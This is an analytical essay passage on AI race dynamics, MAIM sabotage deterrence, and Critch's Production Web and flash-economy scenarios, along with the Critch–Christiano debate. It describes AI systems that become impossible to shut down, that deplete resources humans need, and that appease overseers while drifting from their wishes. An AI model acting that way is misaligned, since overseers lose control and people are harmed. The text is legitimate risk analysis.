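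A simplified example shows how that last result arises. Suppose whichever system comes first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 1,000. Suppose also that A is certain B will launch if A waits. A then faces an expected loss of 100 either way. Launching adds a 90 per cent chance of winning the prize, so A should launch however small the prize or terrible the disaster.

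The result depends on A being certain that B will launch. If there is a 30 per cent chance that B will wait if A does, waiting cuts A's expected loss from 100 to 70. A should then launch only for a prize above about 33. The size of the disaster matters again, because waiting might prevent it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and allows the costs of winning to exceed the benefits. If a state believes they do, it has no reason to race, even if its rival does.

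The AI case also has elements of the other types. If developers all believe their systems are safe and are wrong, the disaster is closer to Type-0, and coordination would have helped only by giving them more time to discover their mistake. The gradual failure in Part I of Christiano's story is closer to Type-2b, because thousands of companies each hand over a few decisions to AI and none could wreck society alone. A treaty between two governments might stop a race to superintelligence without affecting those companies.

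### Policing, world government and tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The most direct is to stop technological development, but he thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. It makes more sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Another way is to change what people want. This can't work against the apocalyptic residual if one person is enough to cause disaster, but it could help a great deal when only a few states have the dangerous technology. If two states got along as well as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming.

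That leaves preventive policing and global governance. As an example of extremely effective policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag's cameras and microphones stream constantly to AI software, which alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Such a system might stop someone from building a bomb at home, but it would do little about a safe first strike, where the state is the danger. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

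Bostrom considers global governance as a way to stop states from striking first. A sufficiently powerful institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors to check that they had. It might also keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated. In theory, one superpower could do the same if it were dominant enough to impose its will on all other states in an emergency.

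Bostrom himself raises the main objection, that these powers could create a lasting tyranny. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that officials might use a system of home cameras lawfully for years and then leave it in place for someone who would abuse it.

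Bostrom replies that he is offering one reason for these powers, and leaves open whether it outweighs the objections. He argues that a blogger could publish a simple way to cause mass destruction tomorrow, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore suggests that states could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, with safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its operation. Building a system carefully in calm times might also keep a state from building a worse one in a panic. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the overall risk of tyranny rose.

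This is a serious but incomplete argument for preparing early. Bostrom deliberately sets the bar for devastation well below extinction, at a level from which civilisation might recover, whereas a worldwide tyranny with no outside rivals might never end. Someone could therefore accept that the world is vulnerable in his sense and still reject the remedy because it risks such a tyranny.

The argument for watching everyone is also weaker for AI than for a bomb that people could build at home, as long as the most dangerous AI systems require large data centres. Inspectors would need to watch those sites and the companies that run them, which is intrusive but doesn't require everyone to wear a camera. Relying on a dominant superpower is a problem because a state that tried to gain such dominance through AI would be doing exactly what its rivals fear.

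### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using that fear to prevent a race. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage, so it would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. With the right precautions, states could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the proposal also includes limits on each state's own AI development.

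In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, MAIM penalizes a state for going fast, and its rival imposes the penalty. *Against racing to AGI* argues that one attraction of this is that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas states in a race want to slow their rivals while speeding up their own work.

But MAIM reverses the order of events in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate with the weapons it has left. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too weak to retaliate. Its threat is therefore closer to a first strike, and it has to judge correctly when the rival is about to succeed.

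AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Suppose 10 out of 200 large training runs are bids for superintelligence, and a spy agency flags 9 of them but also flags 19 of the other 190. More than two-thirds of its 28 alarms are then false. Attacking at every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, but waiting for better evidence might mean acting too late.

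Others doubt the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for the RAND Corporation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, argues that the strategy never settles into a Nash equilibrium and that the uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

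A threat can frighten someone without being fully credible. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls the game theorist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can convincingly threaten to start a fire on purpose, since both would burn, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. MAIM might work like this, with each state holding back because it can't be sure where sabotage would end. But then its deterrent effect comes from the danger of a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* already expects a race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war, and in such a crisis each side might mistake an ordinary data-centre failure for an attack.

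Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will be tempted to use sabotage is more convincing than their claim that this can be made stable. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, former US national security official Jacob Stokes set out what Washington might do if China reached AGI first. His options included infiltration, cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and missiles and bombs, which he considered the most dangerous. His document isn't government policy, but it shows that people with government experience now discuss such attacks openly.

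Cyberattack may not remain an option, though, because developers have good reason to protect their systems against spies and criminals as well as rival states. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The transition could also be dangerous, because a state that sees its rival securing its networks and moving its data centres underground knows that sabotage will soon be impossible and has a reason to strike before the work is finished.

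## Critch, 2021: how competition among automated firms sustains itself

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a danger that comes from many ordinary companies at once, none of which intends to build anything dangerous. Governments would therefore have no single dangerous project to find and sabotage.

An early version appears in a June 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. In it, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how AI could lead to human extinction and which kinds of technical research might help prevent it. Their central term is *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if its effects on the world would be transformative and people could not stop them. Such a technology doesn't have to match human intelligence, and it could be a whole economy of machines rather than a single one.

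ARCHES separates the ways a misaligned prepotent technology might come into use from the social conditions that make this more likely. Competition matters most in two of these conditions. One is an *unsafe development race*, where two teams compete for wealth or power and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. A hurried team is more likely to overlook that its system is prepotent or misaligned. It also has less time for security, so someone may steal the system or an employee may release it by mistake. If one of the teams is an army, it might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to defeat the other.

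The other condition is *economic displacement*, where most people no longer have the power to "bid for the continued preservation of the human species". People can usually get food and shelter in a market because they have work or money to offer. Critch and Krueger imagine companies that run entirely on software, perhaps started by idealists who want finance or supply chains to be more efficient and open. In their scenario, these companies outcompete human institutions, move into mining, oil and forestry, and supply one another. If they can keep an economy growing without people, people have nothing left to trade for influence over it.

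Unlike a race, which makes some other disaster more likely, displacement could itself be a disaster. Critch and Krueger think the machine economy's waste and resource use would threaten people unless the leading companies coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection. No single body would have built this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. ARCHES compares this kind of failure to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own incentives and the combined emissions are dangerous.

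### The Production Web

Critch's 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents displacement as a story. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, working methods and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff for them and even resolve some conflicts. Several technology companies sell competing versions, which take over management jobs in nearly every industry, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that leave most decisions to people start to fall behind, and this puts strong pressure on all of them to automate.

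The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a *production web*, a group of companies that can operate without any outside input. One member develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

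Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the trail of ordinary payments they relied on, and governments struggle to understand how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. In Critch's story, competition law follows the *consumer welfare standard*, which judges companies mainly by their effect on consumers. The courts therefore offer little help, because it is hard to argue that abundant cheap goods have harmed anyone.

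The companies appear to be maximizing production, but their real objectives are large networks of parameters, tuned during the early software boom, that nobody can read. (Critch and Christiano later disputed whether the story needs misaligned objectives of this kind.) By the time everyone agrees that these objectives conflict with human survival, nobody can shut the companies down, because their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

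Competition explains the early part of this story better than the ending. It accounts for why companies adopt the software and why the fast ones prefer to trade with each other. But companies that no longer need to please people could neglect them even without competing, and people cannot shut the companies down because they depend on them and the companies are strongly defended. The legal step is also weaker than it looks, since a legislature can change a legal standard, although it would have to persuade voters to risk losing their cheap goods to prevent a harm they could not yet see.

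### Different steps, same ending

Critch retells the story with some steps changed. In version 1b, software that automates engineers spreads first, and software for managers comes later. In version 1c, the banks keep their customers by automating themselves. The paper trail survives, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit.

In 1c, governments undermine this stronger oversight by competing with each other. Some countries relax their rules to attract production-web companies, and their output, exports and supply of goods boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose significance. When people later ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

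This resembles Christiano's claim that a state that slows AI will fall behind, except that here a state loses by driving companies away. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks that includes a later version of the Production Web, raises the same problem with today's data protection laws. Unless many more places adopt such laws, they may only change where harmful algorithms operate.

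A country with strict rules doesn't always lose, though. If it has many wealthy consumers, foreign companies may accept its rules in order to sell to them. Such a country has considerable power early in Critch's story, when companies still need human customers, but less as companies sell more to one another. Strict rules would therefore work best before the web is complete, when the need for them is also least visible.

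Critch wrote the three versions to end the same way. They illustrate a process that leads to the same outcome when its details change, but they are not evidence that such a process exists in a real economy. He relies on readers finding the stories fairly easy to imagine, and he attributes that ease to the realism of the market forces behind them.

### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

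Critch calls such a process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who leads. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and the others tend to follow.

It may also be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than one person to leave. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI system might achieve little, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all companies compete.

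A process of this kind probably needs a *control loop*, which detects or reacts to departures from a course and corrects them. For example, when an open window cools a room, a thermostat turns on the heating. In the Production Web, the correction comes from customers and trading partners. If a company keeps its human managers, its decisions take longer and its products cost more, so customers leave. The company can then automate after all, or shrink while automated rivals take over its orders. Either way, the economy returns to its previous course.

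*TASRA* separates two pressures that drive this loop. Companies automate to work faster internally, and they prefer automated partners because those deals close sooner. The second pressure grows as more companies automate. Suppose automating costs a company 3 points of profit, but faster deals add 1 point for every tenth of its partners that have automated. The company then profits from automating only once more than 30 per cent of its partners have done so.

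Below 30 per cent, the same pressure works against automation, because a company that automates early loses money and has reason to switch back. So a preference for fast partners can't start the process on its own. The software must first save companies enough money internally to carry them past the threshold, as Critch assumes it does in his story.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explained in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" describes cases where roles explain the important decisions better than particular agents do. A firm's role as a producer that must sell to consumers explains its behaviour better than its name or its founder's opinions. On this view, anyone predicting a multipolar failure should ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether firms are likely to capture their regulators. Gilbert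 thinks the most likely route to such a failure is a market failure that may require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Such grounds would address the step in Critch's story where the courts have no case because goods are cheap.

In their work on structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a danger would remain if one actor behaved differently. Critch adds the question of what would bring the danger back, and notes that they paid little attention to control loops. The answer affects the remedy, because someone who knows that customers' demand for speed restores the pressure can try to change what customers reward. Critch recommends making AI systems and their owners care strongly about human survival, and reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level". He admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level would be in any given industry.

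Some control loops are useful. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in which regulators compete to offer the best ways of controlling AI, because competition might then sustain protection as reliably as it now sustains production.

### Wars and economies at machine speed

In Critch's *flash war*, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each programs its system to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, human officers make the final decision, but the outcome is the same because their governments have publicly instructed them to retaliate and they believe the false report. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that better detectors would help, but he also blames the practice of deterring threats with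 threats. Bostrom's states faced a similar problem, but they attacked because they feared that waiting was worse, whereas Critch's never decide to start a war.

The *flash economy* is a version of the Production Web that takes about two years. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new currency, so it releases free software for building *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), programs that find business deals, negotiate by email and take a share of the profit. After a month there are five DAOs. After five months they have arrangements with almost every major company, and some run anonymous news sites that leak true information to make human firms more willing to deal with them. The DAOs build free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from demanding regulation. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because everything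 seems to be going well. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

These three DAOs agree to divide the planet among themselves instead of fighting over it. People are not a party to the agreement and do not benefit from it. Critch thinks such factories are more likely where many agents compete than where one dominates, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

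*TASRA* gives the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of automated systems interacting badly at high speed. Trading algorithms from many companies reduced the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. The crash shows that a group of systems can cause harm that no single firm intended. But it was a brief malfunction that everybody could see, whereas the flash economy is dangerous because it appears beneficial for so long.

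### When more rivals and more knowledge make a race worse

One of Critch's examples of a RAAP is a race between AI companies that lower their safety standards because any company that maintains them falls behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race and shows where the pressure to lower standards stops.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

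*µ* measures how much skill matters. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by giving up safety. This can easily decide a race in which capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely does when they range from 0 to 10.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* equals 1/*n*, so each team chooses

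*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. With five teams, a *µ* of 2 and an *e* of 1, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the teams care half as much about who wins, the risk falls to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1.

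| What each team knows | *µ* = 2, two teams | *µ* = 2, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because this knowledge gives some of them reasons to cut corners that they would otherwise lack. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. A leader that can see a rival close behind also gives up safety to stay in front, and in the model its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*.

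More teams usually mean more danger, but the table shows an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger contest is less likely to be weak. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than teams knowing only their own, but it can be safer if skill matters little and the teams are fairly friendly.

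These results can be reconciled with the assurance game, where developers benefit from watching one another, because a developer in that game needs to know whether its rival is being careful, while the danger in the race model comes from knowing how capable the rival is. An inspector who could confirm a laboratory's precautions without revealing its progress would help in both. Today's AI companies do nearly the opposite when they publish their models' test scores, which reveal a good deal about capability and little about precautions.

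In the model, safety settles at the level where taking more risk no longer benefits a team. That level is not always zero, and is sometimes complete safety, because the winner would lose everything in a disaster and so every team has a selfish reason for caution. Companies in the Production Web lack that reason, since replacing a manager with software doesn't look like a gamble to the company that does it, and much of the eventual harm falls on people outside the company.

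### Competition in aviation

The aviation industry is a real example of competitors who did not erode safety. Critch cites Will Hunt's study of the industry, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), as a reminder that races can also go to the top or the middle. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm concern for safety when airlines and manufacturers adopt AI.

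Airlines were under pressure to automate, because they compete hard on very thin profit margins and automation promises lower costs and fewer human errors. Yet companies were using AI mainly to plan routes, predict maintenance and support decisions, not to control the aircraft, and they paid for testing voluntarily. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation, which is a little surprising if one expects armies to be the first to hand control to machines.

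Gupta's summary suggests several reasons. A crash is public and can bring fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to a company's reputation, as Boeing found after the crashes of its 737 MAX. New equipment goes through long and difficult certification. The industry also discourages companies from competing over safety, because passengers who lose confidence in one aircraft may stop trusting the others. Airbus withdrew an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's because airlines objected so strongly.

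Hunt's study is good evidence against treating a race to the bottom as inevitable, but it's less reassuring about the Production Web. Aircraft manufacturers are punished for failures that people can see and trace to them, while Critch's companies cause harm slowly and keep their customers happy. The 737 MAX crashes also show that heavy penalties don't always prevent failures, even in a strictly regulated industry. Finally, the caution Hunt found concerned AI that controls aircraft, whereas Critch's story starts with uncertified office software.

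### Are slower firms falling behind?

The claim that companies suffer if they don't automate is the easiest part of Critch's story to test today. To test it, we need to know how many companies use AI and whether those that don't are losing ground.

The best regular measure of AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks companies every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that have at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page based on the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows it rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

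Older figures from the survey are much lower, but they come from a different question. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, calling the technology "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. This seems to have made little difference so far, as the share was 25.0 per cent at the start of November.

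Large companies are much more likely to use AI than small ones. According to averages calculated by Willison in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), about 41 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October, up from around 30 per cent in February. Among companies with fewer than 20 employees, between 21 and 23 per cent were using it. AI users therefore account for a larger share of employment than of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

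Most companies still report no use of AI, and those that do may use very little, since a company counts as a user even if one employee asked a chatbot to help with an advertisement. Critch's story is about companies that let software make their decisions. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are closer to that. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent, according to *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, a digest of such surveys by the software company Fullstory.

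McKinsey found no matching change in profits. The share of respondents who reported an effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Agents may take time to pay off, or companies may be adopting them because they fear what rivals will do. A company can feel competitive pressure before anyone has gained an advantage if it expects someone to gain one.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms were far more likely to use AI than those in the Census Bureau's sample, with 69 per cent doing so, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per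 cent.

These gains are small for a process that is supposed to drive slower firms out of business. If an adopter's output gained 0.8 per cent on a rival's every three years, the adopter would need about 260 years to become twice as large. The comparison is crude, because AI is improving quickly and a few firms may gain far more than the average. The executives also answered early in 2026 or before, when fewer companies were using agents. It is also unclear how well executives can predict such gains. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by TechInformed, found that businesses had become good at predicting whether they would use AI, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match how their industries later performed.

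The clearest sign that non-adopters are struggling comes from a survey of small businesses. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 21 per cent of businesses that rarely or never used AI reported that their revenue fell in 2025, compared with 8.7 per cent of frequent users. Revenue grew at 68 per cent of frequent users and 37 per cent of those that rarely or never used it. As PYMNTS says, this doesn't establish that AI caused the growth. A growing business has more money to spend on new tools and more work to use them on, and the owner of a declining one may be close to retirement and see no point in learning them. Occasional users reported falling revenue at almost the same rate as frequent ones, 9.6 per cent, which is hard to explain if heavy use is what protects a business.

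So there is no good evidence yet that companies are falling behind *because* they don't use AI. A better test would compare similar companies over several years, some of which had adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, to find out which ones lost customers or closed. It would also need to measure trade between companies, which none of these surveys does, because Critch expects automated firms to favour one another.

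Some evidence points the other way. Nearly a quarter of the small businesses in the PYMNTS survey said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14 per cent were earning money by fixing AI's work. This demand could keep slower firms in business for a long time. But it depends on human customers having money to spend, and an automated company buying steel from another automated company has no reason to pay extra for a human salesman.

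## Critch and Christiano on whether competition is dangerous when each AI is aligned

The companies in Critch's Production Web eventually use up what people need to live. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that this happens because the companies' AI systems are misaligned. Critch replied that something similar could happen even if every system served its owner well, because the owners would still be competing and might fail to agree to slow down.

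The dispute is about *single-single alignment*, the intent alignment of one AI system with one person or organisation. Critch thought the world could have a great deal of it and still suffer a *bargaining failure*, an outcome that all parties dislike and could have avoided by reaching an agreement. Christiano and Kosoy thought that good single-single alignment would prevent Critch's stories from happening.

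Aligned systems can produce bad results together. If the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma each left the decision to an AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted, both systems would still go fast, and both owners would be worse off than if both had been careful. Kosoy accepted that AI systems with different owners might end up in this situation, and that researchers might need to design them to avoid it, but she didn't think Critch's stories were examples of this problem.

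### What an aligned company would do

Christiano accepted much of Critch's economics. He agreed that competition would push companies to produce and invest as much as they could, and that a company run by aligned AI would automate fully and trade with other automated companies as any other company would. He asked what would happen to the proceeds. People also work and save under competitive pressure, he argued, but mostly so that they can later have things they want. Markets reward companies for producing but don't require them to value production for its own sake.

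If a pension fund owned a fully automated steel company, the company's AI system might sell steel to other automated companies, reinvest most of the profit and pay the rest to the fund, whose members would buy food and heating. For Critch's ending to occur, the company would at some point have to stop paying the fund, or pay it in money that no longer buys food. Christiano asked which decision by an aligned chief executive would bring this about, and couldn't find one in Critch's story.

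Christiano also questioned Critch's example of board members who can't tell whether their company is serving people or appeasing them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to them, even if every other company's AI were misaligned, because it would need human help to prevent the disaster. He also argued that if machines can still secure electricity and factories for themselves when water and oxygen run short, aligned machines should put as much effort into saving the water and oxygen.

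Another commenter questioned Christiano's starting point because companies today mostly aim to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A shareholder may profit from a factory and also breathe its smoke, but the share price reflects only the profits. An AI system that faithfully raised the share price could therefore harm the company's owners. This is a fair point about companies, but it makes the Production Web a case of optimising a proxy, which Christiano would also call misalignment.

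### Alignment by degrees

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property, when a system can be more or less aligned. In a fuller version of his story, an automated chief executive starts out highly aligned and meets the board regularly for "alignment check-ins", where the members correct its course. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch suggests competition law could be one of the obstacles.

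He also gave a numerical reason for not treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. Raising 1 to the millionth power gives 1, but raising 0.9999 to the same power gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

The illustration works only if errors compound. Each step has to start with the alignment left by the previous one and lose another ten-thousandth of it, as might happen if each AI system designed its own successor. Half the original alignment would then be gone after about 7,000 steps. But a million systems working side by side, each 0.9999 aligned, would still be 0.9999 aligned on average. And if someone restored full alignment after every hundred steps, it would never fall below 0.99. The boards' check-ins served as such repairs in Critch's story, so the illustration fits it best after the boards have dropped them.

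Critch recognised that alignment might repair itself, if systems close enough to perfect alignment tended to move closer. He doubted that this would work except very near perfection, or that it would work under every kind of bargaining among the systems' owners.

### A slip or a betrayal?

Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he didn't think Critch's chief executive was a borderline case. To him, a system that keeps the board content with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings, won't return them when asked, and can be stopped only if you check on him so often that he can no longer act quickly. In his view, alignment research is trying to prevent exactly those systems that behave well only when people can check and that understand their actions will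 kill people.

Christiano is right about the ending of the story. A trustworthy human executive whose board stopped meeting might make some poor decisions, but she wouldn't take the silence as permission to poison the members' water. Critch's account works better for the early stages. Even an entirely loyal executive will make more mistakes when competition leads her board to order her to hurry.

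One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining check-ins that take different amounts of work. If a check-in takes a few people a couple of days, a system that needs check-ins is only slightly misaligned, and a company that skips them is giving in to competition. If each check-in takes a large fraction of the work that went into training the system, the company never had an aligned system. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

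Christiano also saw a tension with Critch's earlier claim that reliability matters so much in decisions to deploy technology that one could almost treat it as the only factor. In the Production Web, companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch answered that companies would wait until a system was reliable enough to protect or improve their competitive position, but not until it was reliable enough for a whole economy of such systems to be safe for people. Christiano pointed out, though, that the owners in Critch's story lose everything too, so the wider danger is also a danger to them.

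### How much does it cost to keep people?

Critch and Christiano came closest to identifying why they disagreed when they discussed how much safety would require giving up. Christiano thought that achieving human values would require giving up extremely little, so the pressures Critch described were too weak "to do anything before the end of time" unless single-single alignment turned out to be hard.

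In a hypothetical example, two companies start out the same size. One ignores safety and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its resources on safety and grows more slowly.

| Growth of the careful company | Its share of the total after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 29.7% a year | 49% | 48% |
| 27% a year | 39% | 28% |
| 20% a year | 17% | 4% |

A company that gives up 1% of its growth remains nearly an equal partner for decades. If it gives up a third, it soon has little influence, even though it grows to 38 times its original size in twenty years.

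Carl Shulman had given an argument for the first case, using the extreme example of a race to settle space between a group that wants to fill the universe with good lives and a rival that wants only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the first group would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could also expand at close to the maximum speed and create most of the good lives later, using the resources it had secured.

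Christiano applied the same idea to saving. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of their income and you reinvest 95 per cent, your share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Even at 30 per cent a year, that much growth takes 35 years. Taxes also typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save less. So a society could give everyone a rapidly improving life and fall only slightly behind.

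Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He disagreed about the early part of a multipolar takeoff, because he thought organisations interested only in power could quickly outcompete the rest then. That situation would be closer to the last row of the table.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the cost of supporting people is separate from the delay of waiting for them. A person needs a roughly fixed amount of food, air and shelter, so the cost of supporting her shrinks as a fraction of a growing economy. Waiting for her approval, however, becomes a greater disadvantage as machines speed up. If a board takes one day to approve a product that took 99 days to design, approval accounts for 1 per cent of the total time. If AI can design the product in a day, approval accounts for half. Shulman's argument covers the cost of support but does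 little to address the delay.

But a company with a fully trustworthy AI system would not have to wait, because it could let the system decide and look at the results later. Waiting is therefore a large disadvantage mainly when alignment is poor or when nobody can tell how good it is. This favours Christiano's view that alignment research was the easiest way to reduce that disadvantage. Critch expected coordination to be a large burden of its own.

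Critch tried to describe an early advantage that didn't come from poor alignment. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within the first, a group emerges that cares more about efficiency and has AI systems aligned with its members. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of the two cultures to meet and regulate it. The group makes its culture more productive, so the second culture feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Eventually neither culture's leaders can control the group they allowed to grow.

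Christiano asked why the efficient group would be more productive. If it was willing to use misaligned AI, the problem was again single-single alignment. If it invested all its income while others spent a little on people, its advantage was tiny. A third possibility was that groups with the same values coordinate better than mixed ones, as Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, had suggested. Critch thought this was an important part of his story, in which the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate so well with one another that they overwhelmed the cultures they came from.

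Christiano tested Critch's account on a hypothetical case in which the United States and China both make widgets. The account implies that the two widget industries should cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. Christiano objected that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the company that gave them away. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the parts of a company that got good at such deals would be fast, simple and less aligned with human survival. That may be so, but a company that serves its owners' interests can make a profitable deal too. Critch never gave the concrete example Christiano wanted, and without one it is hard to see what would give less aligned companies a large and lasting advantage,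 apart from the difficulty of alignment itself.

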